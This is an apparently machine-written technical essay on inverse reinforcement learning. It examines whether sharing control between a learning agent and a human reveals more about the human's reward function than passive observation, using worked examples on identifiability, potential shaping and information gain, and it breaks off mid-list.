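# Sharing Control Between a Learning Agent and a Human to Infer the Human's Values

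## Learning values by watching, and what watching leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the study of how to infer what someone values from what they do. The human knows, at least implicitly, what is worth pursuing, and the agent, a computer program, tries to find out. A reward function represents the human's values by giving each situation a number, higher for better. In the usual set-up, called passive observation, the human takes every step and the agent only watches.

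The problem studied in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is older than the term. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a cost function from optimal behaviour, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Interest within AI safety owes much to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a beneficial machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn them from human behaviour. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present IRL as one way to put those principles into practice.

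The agent can also take part in the task, with the human controlling some steps and the agent controlling others. Some cars already share control this way. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) put 43 people in a driving simulator with a cruise function that plans its speed from map data. Drivers could override it at any time with the pedals or change its target speed with a lever. They tried a fixed version, which kept no record of these corrections, and an adaptive version, which revised its speed plan after every drive. The adaptive version moved each pedal correction slightly earlier along the road because people react late, then averaged the corrected plan with the old one because people overreact. Drivers spent 54.68% of the time intervening with the fixed version and 22.97% with the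 adaptive one, and their satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 on a five-point scale. Everyone drove the fixed version first, so some of the gain may come from practice.

The adaptive version learned a speed for each point on one 4.5-kilometre track. It did not learn why anyone braked where they did, and the plan is useless on another road. In an earlier recording from real traffic, a driver pressed the accelerator four times in a row while the car slowed for two speed limits. Replaying those presses would not have produced the later, smoother deceleration that the driver afterwards said would have been better.

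People often confuse learning the human's policy (what the human does), learning the human's reward function (what the human wants), and earning more reward. Schwager and colleagues pleased their drivers with a rough, local copy of the drivers' behaviour, without using a reward function. It is a separate question whether letting the agent take some of the steps reveals more about the human's reward function than watching alone. Answering it requires an exact account of what watching reveals.

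### An optimal human

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, somebody picks an action $a$, and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, or "dynamics", give the chance of each next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same sum when the next action is $a$.

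Suppose a driver on a main road can either stay on it or turn into a narrow lane that leads to the sea, where the car stays. The driver has no choices to make on the lane or at the sea. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, two drivers with quite different values would both turn into the lane.

| | Main road | Lane | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-lover's reward | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Sea-lover's value | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Lane-lover's reward | 0 | 3 | −1 |
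| Lane-lover's value | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The sea-lover puts up with the lane to reach the sea, while the lane-lover enjoys the lane enough to put up with the sea. For both, turning leads to a place worth 2 and staying leads to a place worth 1, so an agent could watch them for a year and see no difference between them.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

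$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the human follows $\pi$, and $P_a$ is the table when the human always picks $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is just the list of state values under the human's policy. So the inequality compares the places to which the human's own choice leads with the places to which $a$ would lead, state by state, and requires that the human's choice never come off worse. For the driver it boils down to

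$$\tfrac12\big(R(\text{lane}) + R(\text{sea})\big) \ge R(\text{main road}),$$

which both people satisfy, with 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

All the reward functions that pass the test form the feasible set. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the candidates fill a cube, and the driver's turn rules out exactly half of it. The two halves are equal because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ flips the inequality. Both drivers' reward functions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are in the half that remains. Watching the driver turn a thousand more times does not shrink the set any further.

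The all-zero reward function is also always in the feasible set, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell saw this degeneracy as the key difficulty, and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function, but it gives no reason to believe that the human's reward function is the one with the widest margin.

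### A noisily rational human

People do not do the same thing every time, and IRL can turn this to advantage. The usual assumption is that the human picks actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the human picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal behaviour. Under this model a mistake is informative, because cheap mistakes are common and costly ones rare. The frequencies show by how much one action beats another, which a perfectly consistent human would never reveal.

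Economists derive the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person maximises reward plus a private random shock at every decision. Machine learning researchers usually derive it from a person who values both reward and randomness in their own policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give the same choice probabilities when the shocks and the taste for randomness have matching scales, so they cannot be distinguished from any record of states and actions.

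Even so, the extra information does not help with the driver, because with $\beta = 1$ the sea-lover and the lane-lover each turn into the lane about 62% of the time.

### Scale, constants and potentials

Two ambiguities remain however long the agent watches. The milder one is the reward function's scale and offset. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and adding a constant leaves its optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They handle this by rescaling every non-constant reward function to run from 0 to 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

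If the human is noisily rational, doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the agent can learn the scale of the reward only if it already knows how noisy the human is. The constant added to the reward is harmless only when the human cannot change how long the task lasts. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) states this condition. For example, if a driver who is free to park gets five extra points for every minute on the road, regardless of what happens in that minute, the driver will park later.

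Potential shaping does more damage. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, the "potential", and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Along any path the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

As $T$ grows, the first term on the right vanishes, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the human starts. Every plan from a given state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the human's choices don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no transformation beyond shaping and rescaling is guaranteed to leave choices unchanged.

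The sea-lover's and lane-lover's rewards differ by exactly such a term, with a potential of 8 at the sea and 0 elsewhere. When $\gamma = 0.5$, the term adds 4 to the sea-lover's reward for moving from the lane to the sea and subtracts 4 for each further step at the sea, which gives the lane-lover's rewards. Discounted back to the main road, the gain is worth 2 and the infinite series of losses is worth −2, so they cancel.

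For some purposes, differences due to shaping can be ignored, just as a choice of units can. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, collapses all rewards that differ only by shaping into a single representative before training a policy to withstand the worst of them, and proves that this does not change the optimal worst-case value. But rewards that differ only by shaping can also differ in whether the driver likes the sea, which an agent needs to know to plan the driver's holiday.

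### What a complete record fixes

Suppose the agent has watched for so long that it knows the noisily rational human's exact probability of every action in every state. Cao and colleagues asked which reward functions remain, using the variant in which the human values randomness, with weight $\lambda$ (the counterpart of $1/\beta$). Their answer is a formula. Pick any function $v$ of the state whatsoever. There is then exactly one reward function,

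$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

that produces the policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its value function. The logarithm is what the agent learned by watching. The rest is potential shaping, with $-v$ as the potential.

A human's policy doesn't fully determine their reward function because it contains fewer independent numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves ten numbers undetermined, one per state. We can infer from the policy how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is for the human to be in that state.

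Later work has extended the result without weakening it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries it over from finite sets of states to continuous spaces. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalization that selects one reward function from the family, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidates by assuming that the true reward function is sparse or has low rank. Both papers' assumptions about the human may be good, but the agent did not learn them from watching.

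Watching an optimal human leaves still more of the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what each kind of behaviour can and cannot reveal about the reward. An optimal human's behaviour reveals which actions are best in the states the human visits, but not by how much. In other states, the reward can be anything low enough that the human was right to stay away. A noisily rational human, by contrast, eventually tries every action and so visits every reachable state.

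In shared control, an agent can provide coverage by taking the human into unfamiliar states, where it sees choices the human would not have faced alone. If the human is optimal, coverage can reveal things that watching alone never would. If the human is noisily rational, coverage can only help the agent learn sooner what it would eventually have learned by watching, provided the human could have reached those states and nothing else about their situation changed.

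### A second set of consequences

The missing numbers can still be recovered. If the lane leads back to the main road instead of to the sea, the sea-lover stays on the main road while the lane-lover still turns, so their first few choices reveal the difference. Changing the discount factor to $\gamma = 0.9$ also separates them, because the long stay at the sea then counts for more and only the sea-lover turns.

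Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can recover the reward up to a constant if it observes behavior under the same reward function with two sufficiently different dynamics or two discount factors. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for "sufficiently different". The test stacks the matrices $I - \gamma P_a$ for each action, with one world on the left and the other on the right. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the stack has rank $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. The driver's two worlds fail this test. With three states, the rank would have to be 5, but both actions have the same effect on the lane and at the sea, so at most four of the six rows are distinct. The second world lets the agent distinguish the sea-lover from the lane-lover,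 but not some other pairs.

Amin and Singh let the experimenter design the environments freely, which is a lot of power for an observer. If the human acts optimally and the reward depends only on the state, the experimenter can recover everything about the reward except its units, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. At the other extreme, Rolland and colleagues show that some rewards cannot be recovered, however many experts and environments are observed. This happens whenever part of the state changes independently of anyone's actions. For example, a driver may love sunshine, but the choice of road doesn't affect the weather and so can't reveal that preference.

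The positive results also depend on Cao and colleagues' assumption that reward depends only on the state and the action. If reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged under all dynamics with the same discount factor, so observing behaviour in a second environment cannot reveal it. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for this wider class. A reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any average value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Anyone who claims that changed dynamics reveal values is therefore assuming something about the form of those values.

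For the human driver, an agent that may take the next step changes the dynamics. Turning into the lane has different consequences if the agent may turn the car around than if the human will drive on to the sea. Sharing control could therefore in principle provide the second set of dynamics that passive observation lacks. This works only if the human knows about the agent and chooses accordingly. A driver who ignores the agent behaves just as before, so the agent learns nothing new.

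All of this, including any proof that a scheme reveals more about the human's reward, assumes that the agent has the right model of how the human chooses, and it never quite does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists some of the ways people depart from the standard models, such as discounting the future hyperbolically and caring about risk. Having the agent learn the model and the reward together does not solve this, because earlier impossibility theorems show that a preference for simple explanations then still allows degenerate answers.

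### Three measures of "more"

"More information about the reward" can mean a smaller feasible set. The cleanest way to compare data sources is by containment, where one source is more informative than another if it separates every pair of reward functions that the other separates and at least one more. Skalse and colleagues order data sources this way. Many pairs of sources are incomparable under this ordering, and combining two such sources narrows the feasible set further than either does alone. The set's volume gives a numerical measure. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) lays a fine grid over a disk of possible reward weights and computes the share of points that still fit the feedback.

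The volume of the set of reward functions that fit the observed behavior can be a misleading measure of how much remains unknown. Knowing exactly how often a noisily rational driver makes each choice narrows the possible rewards to a set with zero volume, but that set still contains both the sea-lover's reward and the lane-lover's. Numerical distance between reward functions is no better a measure. Skalse, in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies the same way, or arbitrarily close together and rank them in opposite order.

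Another measure is the number of bits of information the agent gains. The agent starts with a probability for each reward function and updates on what it sees, and the information gained is the drop in its uncertainty. If all points of the cube are equally likely at the start and the driver is optimal, the first turn into the lane gives exactly one bit and later turns give none. If the driver is noisily rational, any finite run of choices has nonzero probability under every reward function, so the agent keeps gaining information even though no reward function ever leaves the feasible set.

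*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses where the human's next demonstration should start by how many bits of information about the reward it is expected to provide. The method has to measure uncertainty about the reward because uncertainty about the human's actions can be misleading. Bajgar and colleagues show that an older method, which looks for states where the human's next action is hard to predict, can get stuck at the outset. Their grid world includes a jail that nobody can leave. No action there is better than any other, so the human picks at random, and the older method keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail.

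The third measure is regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy under the true reward function. An agent that copies the turn into the lane has no regret on these roads, even if it hasn't learned whether the person loves the sea or the lane. Bajgar and colleagues therefore build separate methods for gaining information about the reward function and for reducing regret. Once the agent has learned that one action is worse than another, finding out how much worse adds information but doesn't reduce regret. Uncertainty about the person's feelings about the weather doesn't add regret either, if those feelings don't affect what the agent should do.

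Regret depends on what the agent will do with its knowledge, though. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) find, for a given use, the choice whose worst loss over the feasible set is smallest, and call that worst loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use. Suppose the agent knows that it serves either the sea-lover or the lane-lover, and the lane now leads back to the main road. Always staying on the main road would give the lane-lover a loss of 2, while always turning would give the sea-lover a loss of only 2/3, so an agent that must settle on one of the two should turn. The same observations that were perfect for the old roads are less informative for the new ones.

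### Who or what switches control

Any scheme for sharing control needs a rule for who acts when. The main rules are these:

- Chance decides. At each step the agent acts with probability $q$, the agent share, and $q = 0$ is passive observation.
- The human decides, by taking over when the agent errs and handing back afterwards.
- The agent decides, by asking for help when it is unsure.
- A training schedule decides, as in DAgger, where the learner increasingly steers and an expert says what the right action would have been.
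- Surprise decides. In the repeated IRL of Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), the agent acts through a series of tasks, and the human demonstrates only after the agent has done something the human would have done better.
- Nobody decides, because there is no switch: the machine blends both parties' commands at every moment.
- The structure of the task decides, as in assistance games, where human and agent each have their own moves and act for the same reward.

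## What a chance handover of control adds to a human choice

The simplest way to share control is to toss a weighted coin before every step. The agent picks the action with probability $q$, called the agent share, and otherwise the human does. The agent follows its own policy $\mu$ and uses only actions that the human could also take. An action affects the world in the same way whoever takes it, and the agent always knows who took it.

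An agent that doesn't know the human's reward function learns nothing about it from its own actions, so each step it takes is a lost chance to observe a human choice. Handover can make up for this only if it makes the remaining human choices more informative. It can do this by leaving the human somewhere unfamiliar (coverage) or by making the human consider what the agent may do next (changed consequences).

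### Coverage

Suppose a person steers a motorised cart through a building every day and always takes a corridor, which is 2 points better than the detour. Halfway along, the detour splits, and the cart can go through a garden or a car park. The person prefers one of these, but not by enough to make up for the 2 points, so an agent that only watches never learns which.

If the agent controls a share $q$ of the steps and picks the detour half the time when it has control at the fork, the person gets to choose between the garden and the car park on a fraction $q(1-q)/2$ of the trips, at most one in eight. The first such choice gives 1 bit of information if both preferences were equally likely beforehand. The person would reveal the same preference without knowing about the agent, for example if they thought the cart had a faulty wheel.

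Roboticists use coverage to train robots. *DART* (2017) adds noise to a supervisor's actions during demonstrations so that the demonstrations include the kind of errors the robot will later make. One form of this noise applies a random action with a fixed probability, which amounts to handing control by chance to an agent that acts randomly.

The theory came later, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025). It starts from an earlier negative result about robots that learn by copying an expert. A small error takes the robot slightly off the expert's path, where it has no data and makes a larger error. In some systems, if the robot has seen only undisturbed demonstrations, these errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, whatever the learning method. Zhang and colleagues prove that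 adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations prevents this exponential growth. Their main condition is that the expert's own control is stable, so that the effects of a small disturbance die away. The expert doesn't have to respond to the robot's attempts, and the noise doesn't have to adapt to anything.

That guarantee concerns the policy. It bounds how far the robot strays from the expert's path, but a robot can follow the path closely without having learned what the expert wants.

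### Changed consequences

Changed consequences can make even a choice in a familiar place more informative, but only if the human knows that the agent may act later and plans for it. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, analysed this kind of planning, although their planner is a learning algorithm that knows it will sometimes take exploratory actions. At each step, a fixed policy acts with probability $\alpha$, and the planner looks for the best policy for the remaining steps. They show that this is the same as solving an ordinary decision process with altered rewards and altered dynamics. With the human as planner, the agent's $\mu$ as the fixed policy and $q$ as $\alpha$, this is a chance handover, and the human in effect faces

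$$R_q(s,a) = q\,R_\mu(s) + (1-q)\,R(s,a), \qquad P_q(s'\mid s,a) = q\,P_\mu(s'\mid s) + (1-q)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $R_\mu$ and $P_\mu$ are the average reward and the average transition when the agent acts.

In a standard example, a walker crosses a grid with a cliff along one side, and the shortest route follows the edge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses it to contrast two learning algorithms that both take occasional random steps. Q-learning evaluates each route as if there will be no more random steps, and settles on the edge. SARSA includes the random steps in its evaluation, and keeps its distance. Somebody watching the Q-learner would learn only that the edge route is shorter and that falling isn't a goal. The SARSA walker gives up some reward to stay away from the edge, so its route also shows something about how bad a fall is. A human who ignores the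 agent resembles the Q-learner.

If the human is optimal and the reward depends only on the state, the effect on the feasible set is easy to write down. Ng and Russell's condition values every state as if the human will keep control, and under handover only that valuation changes:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{\text{mix}})^{-1} R \ge 0, \qquad P_{\text{mix}} = (1-q)\,P_\pi + q\,P_\mu .$$

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses the corresponding condition for a human and an agent who act at the same time, where $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ also depend on the agent's policy. In either case, a different agent policy gives a different batch of inequalities.

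### The corridor and the vase

Put a fragile vase in the corridor. If it breaks, the person loses $c$ points, and to the agent every value of $c$ from 0 to 40 is equally likely. The person never breaks the vase when steering. The agent, when it has control there, breaks it half the time. The person knows this, knows $q$, acts optimally and doesn't discount. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation is worked out here rather than taken from a paper.)

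A person in full control always takes the corridor, whatever $c$ is, so the agent could watch for years and get 0 bits of information about the vase. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental because, as they show, changing the experiment can sometimes remove it.

With handover, the vase breaks with probability $q/2$ if the person takes the corridor. The corridor saves 2 points and costs $qc/2$ on average, so the person takes it only if

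$$c < \frac{4}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.2$ the threshold is 20, the midpoint of the range. Seeing which way the person goes at the fork then gives 1 bit of information, without the agent having touched the vase.

That assumes the person gets to choose at the fork. If the coin also decides who has control there, the agent sees a human choice only with probability $1-q$. For $q \ge 0.1$ the expected yield of a trip is

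$$(1-q)\,H\!\left(\frac{0.1}{q}\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $0.1/q$ is the probability that $c$ is below the threshold.

| Agent share $q$ | Person takes the corridor if $c$ is below | Bits from a human choice at the fork | Expected bits per trip if the coin decides the fork too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 26.7 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
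| 0.18 | 22.2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.47 | 0 |

Up to $q = 0.1$, the agent poses too little danger to deter even someone with a 40-point vase, so handover reveals nothing. At $q = 1$, the person's choice would be informative, but the person never gets to make one. The information gained peaks near 0.81 bits at about $q = 0.18$. That is slightly below the value of $q$ at which a single choice is most informative, because a smaller $q$ gives the person more choices.

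The trade-off between fewer choices and more informative ones matters less over repeated trips. An optimal person at a fixed $q$ makes the same choice at the fork every time, so the agent needs to see that choice only once. Over $n$ trips, it sees the choice at least once with probability $1-q^n$, and the total yield is $(1-q^n)H(0.1/q)$. At $q = 0.2$, two trips yield 0.96 bits, and more trips can't raise the total above 1 bit.

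### What the bit costs and what it is worth

Handover gives the agent this bit but lowers the person's average score. If the person always chooses at the fork and $q = 0.2$ applies at the vase, half of all people (those with $c$ above 20) give up the 2 points and take the detour. The others take the corridor and lose an average of 1 point in expected breakage. Averaged over $c$, handover therefore loses the person 1.5 of the 2 points per trip. Shani and colleagues give a general bound on such losses. If the person plans perfectly, the loss is at most $\alpha L/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the most that anyone could lose by letting the other policy act once and then carrying on optimally. $L$ is large where a single action can do irreparable damage. The human also has most reason to change course there, so the agent tends to learn most where handover causes the largest losses.

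The bit doesn't help the agent much either. Suppose the agent later has to drive the cart alone, still breaking the vase half the time. It should take the corridor only if it expects $c$ to be below 4. It expects 20 before seeing anything, 10 if it learns that $c$ is below 20, and 30 if it learns that $c$ is above 20. These are all above 4, so it takes the detour whether or not it has learned this bit about the reward function.

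If the person always chooses at the fork and the agent always handles the vase, the result is better even though the choice gives less information. The person now takes the corridor only if $c$ is below 4, which happens one time in ten, so the choice gives 0.47 bits. But those are exactly the cases in which the agent should take the corridor when alone. The $q$ that gives the most bits is therefore not always the best one, because the best $q$ depends on what the agent will use the information for.

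There is some evidence that people do adjust in this way. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people let a robot handle low-risk objects such as plastic bottles even if they didn't trust it much, but stepped in when it reached for a glass unless they trusted it more. That fits a person who considers both how bad a breakage would be and how likely it is. It also exposes a weakness of the inference. The choice depends on the product of the two, so the agent can work out how bad the person thinks a breakage would be only if it knows how likely the person thinks it is.

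A person who misjudges how the agent will act can mislead it about their values. In the formal model in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), an adversary takes control with probability $\alpha$ and does the worst thing possible. A person who expected the agent to act this way would take the corridor at $q = 0.2$ only if $c$ were below 10. Someone with a 15-point vase would therefore take the detour, and an agent that assumed they knew its true breakage rate would wrongly conclude that the vase was worth more than 20.

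### Why a noisily rational human reveals nothing more in the limit

The corridor result depends on the human being optimal. For a noisily rational human, a chance handover adds nothing once the agent knows the human's full policy. The argument, also worked out here, extends Cao and colleagues' formula for all the rewards that fit a policy at $q = 0$.

It assumes that the human knows $q$ and the agent's policy $\mu$, and maximises reward plus the randomness of their own choices, weighted by a known constant that we can set to 1. It also assumes that the agent share is below 1, and that the agent knows the dynamics and the discount factor and has watched the human long enough to know $\pi_q(a\mid s)$, the human's probability of each action in each state under handover.

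Let $Q_q(s,a)$ be the human's value of action $a$, taking later handovers into account, and let $V_q(s)$ be the value of being in $s$ with control. Under this model

$$\log \pi_q(a\mid s) = Q_q(s,a) - V_q(s).$$

If the agent has control at $s$ instead, the human can expect the average of $Q_q(s,a)$ over the agent's actions. By the equation above that average is $V_q(s) + k(s)$, where

$$k(s) = \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\log\pi_q(a\mid s)$$

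is the agent's average of the human's log-probabilities. It is never positive, and it is very negative where the agent often does things that the human would hardly ever do. Before the coin lands, the state is worth $(1-q)V_q(s) + q\,(V_q(s)+k(s))$, or simply $V_q(s) + q\,k(s)$. Now $Q_q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next state, so

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi_q(a\mid s) + V_q(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_q(s') + q\,k(s')\big].$$

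The agent can calculate $\log \pi_q$ and $k$ from its observations. $V_q$ is unknown and has one free number per state, just as when $q = 0$.

To see that these are the same unknowns and not merely as many, take two reward functions $r$ and $\tilde r$ that lead to the same policy $\pi_q$, and subtract one formula from the other. The terms with $\log\pi_q$ and $k$ cancel. With $v$ for the difference between the two value functions,

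$$r(s,a) - \tilde r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

This is potential shaping, and $q$ no longer appears. Conversely, two rewards that differ in this way lead to the same policy at every $q$. So the agent can't tell apart exactly the same pairs of reward functions under handover as when it only watches. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that such potentials are essentially the only ambiguity at $q = 0$. The same now holds for every $q$ below 1.

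Assuming more about the reward, for instance that it depends only on the state, doesn't make handover more informative either, because it removes the same candidates from both feasible sets. A known deadline doesn't change the comparison. Cao and colleagues prove that watching a noisily rational human up to a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time, the agent knows what the final state is worth, and the human's actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. Whether or not these conditions hold, handover adds nothing, because the same subtraction works at each step.

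### Why this is not a second set of dynamics

This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' other theorem, that the human's behaviour under two sufficiently different dynamics fixes the reward up to a constant. That theorem requires the reward to stay the same while the dynamics change, but in Shani and colleagues' equations a possible handover changes both. The human's choice counts for only a fraction $1-q$ of the reward at that step, and the average over the agent's actions makes up the rest. If we add a shaping term to the original reward, this averaging turns it into the matching shaping term for the new dynamics, so the human still has no reason to act differently.

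The result holds however control is switched, whether by chance, because the agent is unsure, or because the human takes over. The shaping terms along a path cancel no matter who picked the actions, so the discounted total changes only by an amount fixed at the start. No switching rule can therefore reveal a potential, as long as the agent draws on the same actions and the human cares only about the discounted total.

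The condition about actions matters because an agent with an action the driver lacks can supply new dynamics under the old reward. The sea-lover and the lane-lover both turn off the main road into a lane that leads to the sea, and their rewards differ only by shaping. Suppose the agent can turn the car round on the lane and the driver can't. If the agent does so more than two times in three, the sea-lover stops turning into the lane, while the lane-lover still does. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, with enough ways of changing the dynamics like this, an agent can recover the whole reward up to scale and a constant. If the driver could turn round too, the agent would only have to watch what the driver did on the lane.

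### How both results can be true

At the fork, an optimal person's choice revealed something about $c$ that watching them never would. Watching a noisily rational person already reveals $c$, as the derivation implies, because such a person sometimes breaks the vase.

With the weight on randomness set to 1, the odds of a person in control breaking the vase are $e^{-c}$ to 1. An agent could calculate $c$ from the exact odds. But if $c$ is 20, the person breaks the vase about once in 500 million passes, so the agent would need the frequency of an event that it will almost certainly never see.

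Under handover the same number turns up at the fork. The agent breaks the vase half the time, so its average of the person's log-probabilities at the vase, $k$, is very nearly $-c/2$. The log-odds of the corridor are therefore close to

$$2 - \frac{qc}{2}.$$

At $q = 0.2$, someone with $c = 10$ takes the corridor 73% of the time, someone with $c = 20$ half the time, and someone with $c = 30$ 27% of the time. If the true value is 20, a hundred human choices at the fork give an estimate with a standard error of about 2 points. An agent that already knew the person's full policy would learn nothing from those choices, but no agent will know the full policy after watching for a realistic length of time.

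*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses this in general terms. It shows that, for rewards built from known features, the squared error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations when each direction of error is weighted by the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the estimate moves away from the truth. No amount of data will settle the directions with no curvature, which are potential shaping and changes to the reward for actions in states that never come up. A direction with very little curvature can be learned in principle, but would take too much data in practice. For a person with $c = 20$, handover at $q = 0.2$ makes the curvature along $c$ about a million times greater per trip, even allowing for the trips on which the agent has control at the fork.

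In the extreme case, an optimal person never breaks the vase, so their behaviour there shows only that breaking it isn't worth it to them. That inequality holds for every $c$ from 0 to 40, and more data won't narrow that range. Handover replaces it with an inequality that contains a number. A chance handover therefore helps with optimal humans, limited data, and states the human hasn't visited. Real people are presumably neither perfectly optimal nor noisily rational in exactly the way the formula requires. But nobody has unlimited data on them, so the negative result is less discouraging than it looks.

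### Fixing the agent share and choosing it

Giving the agent a fixed share of control can teach it less than watching the person would. Suppose the agent already knows that the vase is worth 40 points and wants to know whether the person likes the corridor 1 point more than the detour or 1 point less. A person in full control reveals this immediately by choosing a route, which gives the agent 1 bit of information. With any $q$ above 0.05, the expected loss from breaking the vase is more than 1 point, so the person takes the detour whichever route they prefer, and the agent learns nothing about that preference.

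An agent that is free to choose $q$ doesn't have this problem. It can calculate the expected information for each value of $q$ and pick the value that gives the most. Since $q = 0$ (only watching) is one of the options, the best choice can't be worse than watching, by the agent's own estimate. An agent with bad beliefs about the person can still choose badly. The calculation also holds only if the person knows each new value of $q$.

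The agent also learns more by changing $q$ between choices than by keeping it at the best fixed value. If $q$ stays at 0.2, the optimal person's second choice at the fork repeats the first. But the agent can move the threshold to 10 by setting $q = 0.4$ if the person took the corridor, or to 30 by setting $q = 0.133$ if they took the detour. Each human choice then halves the range, and for any $c$ above 5, five choices narrow it to 1.25 points. The method fails when $c$ is below 4, because the person would take the corridor even if the agent were certain to handle the vase.

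Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a similar gap between fixed and chosen policies in a harsher setting. A leader, such as a wildlife ranger, commits to a policy, and a noisily rational follower, such as a poacher, responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward function well enough to plan against it. In some games, whichever single policy the leader sticks to while learning, no amount of data can make it more than 50% sure of getting within a certain fixed distance of the best result. A leader who keeps choosing new policies based on past responses can approach the best result, with a shortfall that shrinks at a rate of about one over the square root of the number of interactions. Bergerault and colleagues show that no method can improve on that dependence except by logarithmic factors.

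Their follower is noisily rational, so a chance handover could never deliver this gain in the limit. The ranger gets it because patrolling is the ranger's own move, made alongside the poacher's, and it changes what each of the poacher's options is worth. An agent that only takes over some of the human's steps has no moves of its own, though it can change how often the human has to allow for the agent's mistakes.

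## The agent's policy as a way to set the human's choices

An agent with moves of its own can shape the human's choices as well as take over some of the human's steps. Suppose a person steers a cart through a building, and the agent's only job is to unlock doors. The unlocked doors determine where each turn can lead, so by choosing which doors to unlock, the agent also chooses which decisions the person faces.

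Kleine Büning and colleagues call learning of this kind interactive IRL. Human and agent act at the same time and share one reward function, which only the human knows. Each episode goes like this:

1. The agent commits to a policy $\mu$ for the whole episode, and the human sees it.
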